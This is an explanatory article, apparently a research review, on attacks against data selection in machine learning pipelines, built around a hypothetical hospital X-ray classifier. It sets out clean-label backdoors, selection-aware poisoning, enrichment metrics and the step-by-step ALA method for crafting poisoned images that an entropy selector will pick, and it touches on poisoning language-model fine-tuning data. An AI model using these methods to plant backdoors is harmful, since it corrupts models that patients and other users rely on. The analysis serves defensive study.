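# Security threats to data selection in machine learning pipelines

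## How machine learning pipelines choose data

Data selection is the part of a machine learning pipeline that determines which available examples people will label, buy, or use to train or test a model. Pipelines need this step because data is often cheap to collect but expensive to use. Software can make the selection by scoring each example and keeping the highest-scoring ones.

An imaginary hospital uses a classifier to label chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia or other abnormality. Five clinics send the hospital 10,000 new scans a month. Most of the steps in this example have counterparts in published work.

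Active learning selects which unlabeled examples people should label. For example, a hospital may have 10,000 scans without diagnoses, but its radiologists have time to label only 500. The software runs the current model on all 10,000 and sends the radiologists the 500 with the least certain predictions. Labeling these scans should improve the model more than labeling scans it already classifies easily. The scoring rule that picks the scans is called the acquisition function.

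Testing needs labels too. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem in nearly the same terms. Developers have many unlabelled inputs, can label only k of them, and want the k that expose the most misclassifications. The hospital could instead draw its test scans at random, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests for X-rays that software has reported as normal. A random draw will usually find fewer errors per label, but it gives a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong, which a test set picked for its errors can't do.

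In a hypothetical payment scheme, the hospital pays the clinics at the end of each quarter, and pays more to those whose scans improved the model more. Each scan's contribution can be estimated with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, or with influence functions. In *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to score 2,000 training X-rays by their contribution to a pneumonia detector's accuracy on 500 other X-rays. Three radiologists then re-read the 100 lowest-scoring images and, by majority vote, found 65 with wrong labels, compared with 20 among 100 random images. The study valued single images, but a hospital could set a price per clinic by adding up the values of each clinic's images.

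Some errors appear only once doctors use the model. If the log holds 300 of these errors and the engineers can investigate only 20, they rank them by potential harm and by how often errors of that kind recur. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in cardiovascular imaging, recommends finding the precise cause of a decline in performance before choosing a remedy, which may be new training data, recalibrated parameters or a different training method. After the repair, the team should repeat every test it ran before first deploying the model.

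The last decision is when to retrain. A model's accuracy can drift downwards as clinics replace their scanners and patient populations change. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reviews monitoring methods including CheXstray, which combines scan metadata, predicted probabilities and image features into a single drift measure and compares recent scans with a reference dataset. When such a measure crosses a limit the hospital set in advance, staff investigate. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as one option after that investigation and warns against retraining automatically after every shift. If the staff do retrain, they must again select which of the accumulated scans to train on.

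### The common form

Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, split every selection method into a utility function, which gives each data point a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision. They wrote about text, where the number might be a web page's estimated quality, but the same split fits the hospital. In its simplest version there is a pool P of N items, a score s(x) for each item x, and a budget k. The selector, meaning the component that does the scoring and choosing, computes s(x) for all N items, sorts them and keeps the top k:

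S = the subset of P with |S| = k that maximises Σ s(x) over x in S

The budget is often easier to use as a fraction of the pool, b = k/N. For the hospital's labelling step, b = 500/10,000, or 5%. A supplier is anyone who contributes items to the pool, as the five clinics do. Reference data are the data a selector evaluates candidates against, such as the 500 X-rays on which Tang and colleagues measured accuracy.

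| Step | Items in the pool | What the score estimates | What selection saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Unlabelled scans | How much a label would improve the model | Radiologists' time |
| Testing | Unlabelled scans with predictions | How likely the prediction is to be wrong | Radiologists' time per error found |
| Payment | Clinics, or their scans | Contribution to accuracy on reference data | Money spent on data of little use |
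| Repair | Logged errors | Harm and recurrence | Engineers' time |
| Retraining | Recent periods; then stored scans | Drift from reference data; then expected gain | Computing and repeat testing |

The scores in that table are estimates, because nobody knows how much a label will help before the radiologist supplies it, or whether a prediction is wrong before someone checks it. The selector therefore always optimises a stand-in for what the hospital wants.

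With a fixed budget, whether an item is selected also depends on the other items in the pool. A scan that scores 1.2 is labelled in a month when fewer than 500 scans score higher, but not in a month when 600 do. A threshold instead keeps every item that scores above it, regardless of the rest of the pool, so the number of items kept varies. The retraining alarm uses a threshold. Albalak and colleagues also describe mechanisms that include an item with a probability that depends on its score, and pipelines that run several selectors in sequence and keep only the items that pass all of them.

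The score s(x) can also depend on data other than x. Some methods give an example a higher score when it matches a target distribution, for instance when it is similar to documents of known quality. Others aim for diversity and give an example a lower score when the pool already contains many like it.

### Three measures of uncertainty

The hospital's labelling step needs a numerical measure of uncertainty to find the examples the model is least certain about. Three measures are common, and all use only the probabilities the model assigns to the classes, written here as p₁, p₂, p₃ in descending order.

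- Entropy is H(x) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely, which for three classes gives log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.
- Margin is p₁ − p₂, the gap between the two most likely classes. A small gap means high uncertainty, so a selector that keeps the highest scores uses s(x) = −(p₁ − p₂).
- Least confidence is 1 − p₁, the probability left over after the most likely class.

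(A fourth measure, the Gini score, is common in choosing test cases.) Suppose the model has produced these predictions for three scans:

| Scan | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| B | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 1.23 | **0.05** | 0.50 |
| C | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | **1.57** | 0.10 | **0.60** |

The entropy of scan C is 0.40 × 1.32 + 2 × (0.30 × 1.74) = 1.57 bits, close to the maximum. The entropy of scan B is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.45 × 1.15 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.23 bits. If the radiologists can label only one of the three scans, entropy and least confidence select C, margin selects B, and no measure selects A.

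The measures disagree because of the third class. On scan B, the model has almost ruled out "other abnormality" and gives the remaining two classes nearly equal probabilities. Margin uses only the gap between the top two probabilities, so it ranks B as more uncertain. Entropy uses the whole distribution, which is flatter for C, so it ranks C as more uncertain. With only two classes, the three measures always give the same ranking, because p₁ determines the whole distribution. With more classes, the better choice depends on the aim. The usual intuition is that margin suits a hospital that wants fewer wrong classifications, and entropy suits one that wants better probabilities.

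All three rely on the current model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* points to as a weakness. If the model assigns 0.98 to the wrong class, the scan scores near the bottom of the list and no radiologist sees it.

The estimate changes as labelling goes on, because active learning is a loop. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) describes the loop. A model trains on a small labelled set L, then a sampling function scores the unlabelled pool U and picks k items. An oracle (here, the radiologist) labels them, they move into L, and the model trains again. The cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out or the model is good enough. The scans chosen in one round therefore affect the scores of every scan in the next.

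*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a toy example with 400 points from two overlapping clouds. A classifier trained with 30 randomly chosen labels reached an accuracy of 0.7, and one trained with 30 labels chosen by uncertainty reached 0.9. The gap was smaller on a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, where 30 labels gave an accuracy of 0.730 with random choice and 0.810 with choice by uncertainty.

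The saving also depends on the budget, as a medical case closer to the hospital's shows. In *When uncertainty guides learning*, Akter, Al Farid and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to label CT slices of kidneys as normal, cyst, stone or tumour. They began with 200 labelled slices and added the 300 with the highest entropy in each of six rounds, reaching 2,000 of the 8,716 slices available for training. In the first round, 227 of the 300 were kidney stones. This is consistent with the starting model's accuracy on stones, which was only 34.6%, its lowest for any class.

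At 2,000 labels, the mean test accuracy over five runs was 99.71%, compared with 99.37% for random selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). Akter and colleagues place the advantage in the early rounds, when labels are scarcest. Their absolute figures need some caution because the dataset has no patient identifiers, so slices from one patient may be in both the training and test sets. The paper also reports an average of 29 errors per 1,865 test images, whereas an accuracy of 99.71% implies about five.

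### Coresets and random samples

When the hospital retrains, it has labels for many of its stored scans. To avoid training on all of them, it can build a coreset, which *Data Selection for ERMs* (2025) defines as a small weighted subset that approximately preserves some key property of the full dataset, such as the loss. The weights let one scan represent many, so if the coreset keeps only one of 200 nearly identical normal scans, that scan can count 200 times. For neural networks, the property to preserve is usually the trained model itself, so a network that learns only from the coreset should end up close to one that learns from every stored scan. *Active Learning with Low-Rank Structure for Data Selection* (2026) traces this formulation to earlier work on active learning.

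Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, state the goal as an optimisation: among all subsets within the budget, find the one whose trained model has the lowest expected loss on new data. Solving this directly would mean training a model on every possible subset, so practical methods fall back on proxies. One of the best known is k-Center Greedy, which tries to choose S so as to minimise

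max over xᵢ outside S of (min over xⱼ in S of d(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where d is a distance between scans, normally between the feature vectors that a neural network computes for them. In words, no scan should lie far from its nearest representative. The greedy algorithm starts with one scan and keeps adding whichever scan is farthest from all those chosen so far.

A random sample of k items from N gives every item the same chance of selection, k/N, whatever it contains. If ten of 1,000 stored scans show a rare fracture, a random sample of 50 contains half a fracture scan on average, and about 60% of the time it contains none. K-Center Greedy will tend to include one if the fracture scans lie far from the others in feature space. For the same reason, it will also tend to include a scan with a ruler left in the frame.

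Random sampling is a surprisingly strong baseline. Large datasets are so repetitive that a random subset often covers most of their content, and choosing one requires almost no computation. Moser and colleagues report that random sampling tends to fall behind other methods once more than about 90% of the data is discarded. The hospital's monthly labelling is well past that point, since it selects only b = 5% of the data. Coreset selection differs from active learning mainly in that it typically assumes the data is already labelled, while active learning has to obtain the labels, but Moser and colleagues stress that many techniques work in both settings.

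### Poisoning, backdoors and attacker access

This section has so far assumed that data suppliers are honest. Poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. In evasion, by contrast, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input to a finished model, for example by rewording a spam email until it gets past a filter.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works normally, so ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal it. In the classic image example, *BadNets* (2017) added a small picture, in one version a yellow square, to training images of stop signs and changed the labels to "speed limit". The trained models classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. When the researchers photographed a real stop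 sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Anyone who checked those training images would have seen stop signs with the wrong label. Clean-label poisoning avoids this because the labels are correct. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) describes one method, in which the attacker takes images that belong to the target class, alters them slightly so that they look less typical of that class to a model, and then adds the trigger. A model trained on these images learns to associate the trigger with the class. In the hospital's case, the poisoned item would be a healthy patient's scan with a faint added pattern, which the radiologist would correctly label "normal". If the model learns to associate the pattern with "normal", it may also classify a later pneumonia scan with the same pattern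 as normal. In active learning, human annotators or trusted pipelines supply the labels and an attacker can't change them. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, note that clean-label poisoning matters most in such settings.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021) call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no exact information but inevitably has some general knowledge. For example, anyone can guess that a chest X-ray classifier trains on chest X-rays. A grey-box attack falls between the two, and the attacker typically knows the features, architecture and learning algorithm but not the data or the parameters.

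These categories developed around the model. Xiong and colleagues divide a pipeline into data collection, preprocessing, feature extraction, training and testing, prediction, and retraining, with no separate phase for selection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise sorts attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. When a selector sits between the suppliers and the model, knowledge of the selector is separate from knowledge of the model. If the hospital has published its method, a clinic might know that the hospital ranks scans by entropy but have no access to the model whose probabilities go into the formula.

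## What counts as an attack on selection

Suppose one of the hospital's five clinics wants the model to classify pneumonia scans with a faint pattern as "normal". It adds the pattern to 20 scans of healthy patients and submits them to the month's pool of 10,000. The radiologists will label only 5% of the pool, so if the 20 scans score like the others, about one of them will be labeled and used in training. One scan is unlikely to plant a backdoor, so the clinic has a reason to alter the scans a second time, to make the current model unsure about them so that the selector sends them to the radiologists.

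The second alteration makes this a selection-aware attack, meaning one whose data the attacker shapes to the selector's rule as well as to the model. Write C for the honest data and A for the attacker's items. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker chooses A to maximise the harm done by a model trained on all of C and A together. With a selector in between, the problem becomes:

choose A to maximise harm(model trained on T), where T = the k highest-scoring items in C ∪ A

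*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for selectors that pick fine-tuning examples for language models. The paper points out that each of the attacker's items must now score highly enough to enter T and still carry its payload, the part that does the harm after training. These requirements conflict because changes that raise the score tend to weaken the payload.

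Some attacks on selection have no payload. A clinic that only wants more money doesn't care what the model learns, and someone who only watches which scans the hospital keeps may submit no data. It helps to sort attacks by what the attacker wants.

| Goal | Example at the hospital | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Getting data in | A clinic makes its backdoored scans look uncertain, so radiologists label them | Survival rate of the attacker's scans |
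| Keeping data out | The maker of a faulty scanner adjusts its images so that the model is confidently wrong about them and nobody checks them | Drop in the survival rate of those images |
| Gaining undeserved credit | A clinic shapes its scans to score well on the hospital's reference X-rays | Payment beyond what the data is worth |
| Learning secrets | A clinic sees which of its scans the hospital kept and infers something about the reference patients | Accuracy of the inference compared with guessing |

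With a fixed budget, getting data in and keeping data out are partly the same attack, because every item that enters T displaces another. A clinic could push a competitor's scans below the cutoff just by submitting enough higher-scoring scans of its own. This doesn't work if the cutoff is a fixed score.

### What the attacker controls

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 assets of a production pipeline and 11 kinds of access an attacker might have. The assets include data extraction, labelling and feature selection, but no component that ranks individual records under a budget. The kinds of access are still useful here, because access to raw data, validation data, the model and its predictions corresponds roughly to four things that someone attacking selection might control or see.

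Attackers most commonly control some of the items in the pool. Both Ren et al. and Zhi et al. study attackers who can change only the data they submit, not the selector, the honest data or the training procedure.

Control over reference data is rarer but potentially more powerful. Five altered images are 0.05% of the hospital's monthly pool but 1% of the 500 reference X-rays it uses to judge every clinic. Changing the reference data can also change the scores of honest items, which an attacker who only adds items to the pool usually can't do directly.

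An attacker who controls the scoring model can give any item any score. The attacker could gain this control by tampering with a model that the hospital downloads from a public repository. In active learning, an attacker who initially controls items in the pool can also gain some influence over the scoring model, because it is retrained on the selected scans.

Finally, the attacker may see only the output, such as a list of accepted scans or a quarterly payment. The attacker can still use it to try to learn secrets, and a supplier can use it as feedback for the next submission.

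What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can change. In Zhi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can read every parameter of the scoring model but can alter only incoming images. Describing an attack only as "white-box" leaves out what the attacker can change.

### Related attacks

Ordinary poisoning studies usually assume that the poison reaches training. This is reasonable when a company trains on everything it collects, but a selector with a 5% budget discards most of the data. A study without a selector therefore measures what poison does once it is in the training set, but not how much of it would be selected.

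Evasion at run time is harder to separate from attacks on selection, because in both cases the attacker alters an input, such as a medical scan, to change a model's output. If the output is used only to diagnose a patient, the attack ends with that diagnosis. It is an attack on selection when the output is used to choose which scans radiologists label for training, since the altered scan can then change the next model.

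Data selection picks examples, the rows of a data table, whereas feature selection picks measured properties, the columns. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked three feature selection methods for a detector of malicious PDF files. Each column counted how often one of 114 keywords appeared in a file. One of the methods, LASSO, trains a linear model with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, and keeps the columns with nonzero weights.

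The attackers added files to a training set of 300 and adjusted their keyword counts step by step to increase the detector's error. When the added files made up 20% of the training data (75 files), LASSO's classification error rose from about 2% to 20%. The choice of columns broke down much earlier. To measure it, Xiao and colleagues compared the columns chosen with and without poison, using an index that corrects for chance overlap:

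I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Here d is the number of columns, k the number chosen each time and r the number that both choices share. With d = 114 and k = 30, two random choices would share about 7.9 columns on average, which gives an index of zero. LASSO's index fell close to zero with less than 5% poison. The index fell less for ridge regression, which spreads its weights more evenly across columns.

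Every added file went into training, so these attackers never had to get past a row selector. The framework still carries over well to row selection. It separates the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and it sorts goals into integrity (a small change that helps the attacker later), availability (general damage) and privacy. Undeserved credit fits these categories awkwardly, because the model may work well while the hospital pays the wrong clinic.

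Their attack worked about as well when the attackers had only a substitute dataset from the same source as when they had the real training data. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) formally studies how much knowledge of the data helps an attacker, including in feature selection, and finds that attackers who know the rest of the data are more powerful than attackers who don't. If the selector has a budget, attackers can also use this knowledge to estimate the cutoff.

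Attackers can also select data themselves. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) divides a backdoor attack into selecting clean examples, poisoning them and mixing them back into the dataset. Most earlier attacks selected examples at random. Li and colleagues instead looked for examples that contribute more to the backdoor, partly by tracking which poisoned examples a model learns and then forgets during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, this raised the attack success rate from 87.1% to 92.3% at a poisoning ratio of 0.01.

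The effect can be much larger in language models. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) held the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which examples were poisoned. Across three backdoor settings, attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. Finding the best set is difficult because there are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples from 900, and testing one set means fine-tuning a model. Ranking examples one at a time takes less compute, but it doesn't account for how they combine, since two strong examples may be redundant and two weak ones may be more effective together. Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the strength of whole sets and tested only the most promising.

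The victim in that work trains on the whole poison set, so the attack isn't an attack on selection. If the victim also used a selector, the two problems would interact. A poison set chosen because its nine examples work well together might lose most of its strength if the selector dropped three of them.

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) includes a test that comes closer to combining them. The attacker knows how the defender picks a clean coreset, so the attacker reduces the dataset to its most informative half, poisons that half and releases it as if it were the full dataset. The defender then has less redundant data to throw away. The defence still lowered attack success considerably, with a modest drop in accuracy.

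### Enrichment and its ceiling

An attacker who gets 90 poisoned records into training may have beaten the selector or may just have submitted a lot of records. Enrichment separates these cases. Let the pool hold N records, of which m are poisoned, and let the selector keep k records, of which j are poisoned. Enrichment is the poison share of the selection divided by the poison share of the pool:

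E = (j/k) / (m/N)

Rearranging the same four numbers gives

E = (j/m) / (k/N) = survival rate / b

where b is the budget as a fraction of the pool. Since the survival rate can't exceed 1, E can't exceed 1/b.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 records contains 100 poisoned ones, and a selector keeps 1,500 records, 90 of them poisoned. Poison makes up 90/1,500 = 6% of the selected data and 1% of the pool, so enrichment is 6. Dividing the fraction of poisoned records kept by the fraction of all records kept gives the same answer, 0.90/0.15 = 6. If the selector kept every poisoned record, enrichment would reach its maximum of 1/0.15 ≈ 6.67. A random draw of 1,500 would keep 15 poisoned records on average, for an enrichment of 1.

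E has a second ceiling when the attacker supplies more records than the budget can hold. If 3,000 of the 10,000 records are poisoned, at most 1,500 of them can be selected. The selection would then be entirely poison, compared with 30% of the pool, so E can't exceed 3.33. In general, the ceiling is the smaller of 1/b and N/m.

Ren and colleagues write enrichment in terms of the two groups of records competing for places. Let r = m/N be the poisoned fraction of the pool, S_p the survival rate of poisoned records and S_c the survival rate of clean ones. The selected records are the survivors from both groups, so b = rS_p + (1 − r)S_c, and therefore

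E = S_p / (rS_p + (1 − r)S_c)

This is called an upper-tail identity because a record survives only if its score falls in the top fraction b of all scores. In the worked example, 1,410 of the 9,900 clean records survive, so S_c = 14.2% and the denominator is again 0.15. The budget is a weighted average of the two survival rates, so E is above 1 exactly when poisoned records survive more often than clean ones. How often poisoned records reach the top fraction matters more than their average score. If half of them score very high and half very low, their average may look ordinary even though 50% of them survive.

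When poison is rare, E is close to the ratio S_p/S_c, which is 6.3 in the example. The approximation gets worse as poison becomes more common. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, where about 9–10% of the pool was poisoned, its median error was 22%.

In one of those experiments, E reached its maximum. A selector that scores records by quality kept 223 of the pool's 1,488 records, including all 93 poisoned ones, which contained insecure code. E was therefore 6.67, and the poisoned share rose from 6% of the pool to 42% of the training data.

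Comparing enrichment across budgets can mislead because the maximum possible enrichment depends on the budget. Ren and colleagues also report an enrichment of 10.78 for false facts at a 1% poisoning rate, but that selector kept only the top 5%, where the ceiling is 20, which implies that about 54% of the poison survived. The attack with the smaller enrichment got all of its poison through. Reports of E should therefore include b and the number of poisoned records.

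Enrichment is also limited in practice because computing it requires knowing which records are poisoned. Researchers know this because they made the poison, but the hospital doesn't, so it can compute E only in a test with scans it has poisoned itself.

### The argument that every selector is an attack surface

An attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can affect a system. Zhi and colleagues tested attacks on active learning, then wrote that test case selection, data valuation, repair and retraining "could be similarly exploited". They ran no experiments on those four. Their claim is plausible, but it rests on an argument with four premises:

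1. Outsiders can reach the pool.
2. They can predict the score of an item, or move it.
3. Moving the score leaves the payload intact.
4. What the selector picks has consequences.

If all four conditions hold for a pipeline, its selector is an attack surface for poisoning. Whether they hold depends on the pipeline, so we can't assume this of every selector.

Outsiders can often alter the data pool. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) argues that unlabelled data is only useful if people review it less than labelled data, which also makes it easy to poison. His attack manipulated the trained model with malicious examples making up 0.1% of the dataset. Xiao and colleagues note that spam filters that retrain on users' mail are also exposed, since anyone with an account can change what is in their own inbox.

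However, some pools are closed to outsiders. The hospital's repair log contains errors that its own staff recorded, and its test scans may all come from its own machines. Someone who can write to those databases probably has easier options than manipulating a ranking, such as changing the labels. The hospital could determine whether outsiders can add to each pool by tracing where the items came from and sending a harmless marked scan through the normal submission route. If preprocessing removes the mark, a faint trigger might not survive either.

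**Can they predict or move the score?** The best evidence against this comes from Zhi and colleagues' own experiments. When they crafted poisoned images using one model and submitted them to a selector using another, the selector chose them about as often as random selection would have. This happened even when the two models differed only in their random starting weights. Different models are often uncertain about different images, so a clinic that knows the scoring rule may still not know which scans will rank highly.

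An attacker who can query a model may not need to see its parameters. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) attacked active learning without them, by sending the model up to about 520,000 queries. In their most restricted setting, they saw only the predicted labels. Ren and colleagues' attackers score their own records with a copy of the selector, which is realistic when the selector uses a public language model. A hospital's private classifier is harder to attack, particularly if the clinics can't query it.

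Random selection is the clear exception to "every selector", because an attacker can get more items selected only by submitting more. For other selectors, an experiment could settle the question by giving the attacker exactly the information a real supplier has, perhaps a published description of the method and last quarter's payments, and comparing how often the same items are selected with and without the attacker's changes.

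Ren and colleagues found that some payloads couldn't get past certain selectors. In the experiment where one selector kept all 93 records with insecure code, another, which scores records by difficulty, kept none. The second selector was no safer in general, since it strongly favoured records that taught a model to refuse harmless requests. Some payloads seem to be incompatible with some scores because the features that make a record harmful also make it rank badly.

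The attacker can respond by choosing the payload first, generating many versions of each record and submitting the highest-scoring version that still contains the payload. Ren and colleagues used this method with a fixed generator. A generator trained against the selector might do better, so a survival rate of zero in their tests doesn't prove that a pair is safe.

A high survival rate doesn't prove that the payload works. With one of Zhi and colleagues' two triggers, attack success in one comparison stayed around 10%, about what chance would give with ten classes, even when they forced every poisoned image into training. To test whether shaping poison to survive selection changes how much harm it does, researchers would train one model on shaped poison and another on the same number of unshaped items, then compare the results.

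Attacks on payment don't need this premise. If a clinic only wants a higher valuation, it only has to move the score. The same is true of a scanner manufacturer that wants its errors to rank too low for anyone to investigate. In this respect, valuation and repair may be easier targets than active learning, which is a reason to test them but doesn't show that the attacks work.

In a control experiment by Ren and colleagues, the selector's choice of poisoned records made no difference to the model's accuracy when the amount of poison was held equal. They fine-tuned a language model on 625 clean records and 200 records with false facts, which the selector had chosen from a set of 500. They then repeated the training with 200 false-fact records drawn at random from the same set. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness was 30.7% both times, compared with 36.2% for a model trained on clean data.

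This was one run per condition, and selection could still matter by changing how many poisoned records get through. In a separate experiment, Ren and colleagues replaced a selector with a random draw of the same size from the whole pool. Far fewer poisoned records got through, and the rate at which the model refused harmless requests fell from 19% to 1%. Muhamed and colleagues' range of 3% to 80% also suggests that which poisoned records the model trains on can matter a great deal for some backdoors, though it didn't for these false facts.

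An experiment therefore needs two controls. Comparing the selector with a random draw from the whole pool measures its total effect. Comparing it with a random draw of the same number of poisoned records shows whether it also picks poisoned records that are more harmful than average. Test selection affects a decision rather than a trained model, so an experiment would have to measure whether the decision changes. For example, if a manufacturer keeps its scanner's failures out of a hospital's 500 test scans, the experiment would check whether the hospital then deploys a model it would otherwise have rejected.

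## Choosing examples to label

Active learning by design meets several of the conditions for an attack. Outsiders supply the pool, the selected items go into training, and the scoring formula is public. A given model always gives the same scan the same score, so a clinic with a copy of the hospital's model could score its scans before submitting them and alter the ones that would not be selected.

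The clinic wouldn't know where this month's cutoff will fall, but uncertainty has a maximum, so the clinic can simply aim for that. Take a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, where the sign of f(x) decides the class and the model is least certain where f(x) = 0. An attacker can move any point x to that boundary in one step:

x′ = x − (f(x) / ‖w‖²) w

No legitimate point can be more uncertain than x′, so a selector that picks the most uncertain point will choose x′ or a point tied with it. Neural networks have no simple formula for finding such a point, but an attacker can approximate one by trial and error.

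The problem is clearest in malware detection, because malware writers also supply part of the pool. The paper *Trident* describes active learning, in which experts periodically label new samples for retraining, as the main technique for keeping detectors up to date.

### Early attacks

In *Adversarial Active Learning*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) argued that security needs active learning more than most fields do, because attackers keep changing their methods, so defenders keep needing new labels. They also argued that active learning introduces new vulnerabilities, and proposed a software testbed for studying them.

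Miller (a different Miller), Hu and colleagues (2017) criticised the 2014 paper's attack in *Adversarial Learning*. In a two-dimensional example, the attacker added one point per round near the decision boundary, choosing the point that would hurt accuracy most. The attacker knew the classifier after every round and even the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows in practice. Miller, Hu and colleagues also found that the attack seemed to depend on the human labeller mislabelling some of the added points.

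Miller, Hu and colleagues then showed that an attack could work with correct labels. Their attacker moved every available point onto the boundary, as in the formula above, and submitted the one whose label would improve the classifier least. On two overlapping clouds of points, this raised the error for about the first 15 labels. The classifier then recovered, and extra points on the boundary may even have helped once it was nearly right.

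The attacks delayed learning for much longer when the classifier had to tell handwritten fives from sixes using 784 pixels. Some of the attacker's images looked like a five and a six on top of each other. A person could have refused to label these, but the experiment used a second classifier, trained on all the data, to label them. The attacks only slowed learning and didn't plant a backdoor.

### How ALA works

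ALA, an attack by Zhi and colleagues, targets a deployed, accurate model that has to adapt to new data unlike its training data. The attacker can read the current model and alter some of the new images before they enter the pool, but can't touch the original training data or the labels. The goal is a clean-label backdoor for a class the attacker chooses.

ALA builds its poison in four steps:

1. Rank the new images by entropy under the current model. Go down the list, checking each image's true class, until there are enough images from the target class to make up 0.5% or 1.0% of the pool.
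2. Make 100 variants of each image by adding noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness and contrast.
3. Add the trigger to every variant and keep the variant with the highest entropy. The trigger goes on before scoring because it changes the model's uncertainty too.
4. Remove the trigger, use the winning variant as the new starting image, and repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 15 times. The best version with the trigger goes into the pool.

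The experiments used two existing triggers. SIG adds light and dark stripes that follow a sine wave. CL adds a small patch to images that an adversarial attack has already made harder for a model to recognise.

Zhi and colleagues used three datasets of small images, each with ten classes: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). They imitated unfamiliar data by corrupting test images with effects such as blur or noise. In each of ten rounds, the selector chose 1% of the pool for labelling, or 10% in total. The team attacked each class in turn and averaged the results, so a model without a backdoor would score about 10%.

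On CIFAR-10, with SIG and 0.5% poison, entropy selected 23.8% of the poisoned images in the first round without the repeated optimisation and 89.4% with it. The latter figure is an enrichment of about 89, close to the maximum of 100. After ten rounds, the attack succeeded on 43.7% of test images with the trigger, compared with 16.4% under random selection. When the researchers forced all the poison into the first round, the success rate was 46.0%, which they treat as an estimated upper bound.

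| Dataset and share of poison (SIG) | Poison selected in round 1, before → after optimisation | Final attack success, entropy | Final attack success, random | All poison forced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 23.8% → 89.4% | 43.7% | 16.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0% | 11.9% → 73.4% | 48.1% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1.0% | 7.8% → 79.4% | 34.2% | 21.6% | 31.5% |
| SVHN, 1.0% | 43.6% → 86.1% | 94.0% | 84.4% | 94.3% |

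The table leaves out SVHN at 0.5% because the published selection rates for the two triggers are almost identical, which may be a copying error. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack scored slightly above the "upper bound", so it isn't a true limit.

Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 came before any optimisation. Adding the trigger to images the model was already uncertain about gave 29.7% attack success at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Five rounds of optimisation raised this to 43.6%. Ten more rounds increased the share of poisoned images selected for labelling from 75.4% to 89.4% but made no real difference to attack success.

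ALA did worse against margin, the gap between the two most likely classes. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, optimisation raised first-round selection from 4.6% to 32.4%, and final attack success from 21.0% to 30.0%. One likely reason is that ALA always optimised entropy, whichever score the selector used. Entropy and margin can rank examples differently, as they did for scans B and C in the earlier example. An attacker who knew the selector used margin could optimise margin instead and might do better. Against least confidence, ALA did slightly better than against entropy, reaching 48.2%.

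Attacks also sometimes failed even when most of the poison was selected. With the CL trigger on CIFAR-10 at 0.5% poison, entropy selected 80.8% of the poison in the first round, but the attack succeeded only 25.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% when all the poison was forced in. The unselected fifth of the poison seems too small to explain the gap. The noise and blur that raise entropy may also damage the CL trigger, which would be an example of the conflict between score and payload that Ren and colleagues describe. Zhi and colleagues conclude that CL is ineffective in active learning. That conclusion fits the results on SVHN, where CL never rose above chance, better than those on CIFAR-10.

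### Where the 94% comes from

The paper's abstract reports attack success of up to 94%. That figure comes from SVHN with the SIG trigger and a 1.0% poisoning rate, where entropy and least-confidence selection both reached about 94%. But random selection reached 84.4% in the same setting, so exploiting the selector added only about ten percentage points.

Under random selection, poison made up about 1% of the labelled images, the same share as in the pool. That was already enough to plant a strong backdoor on SVHN with this trigger. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence about selection, because there the selector strengthened the backdoor from weak to moderate.

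### What the attacker needs

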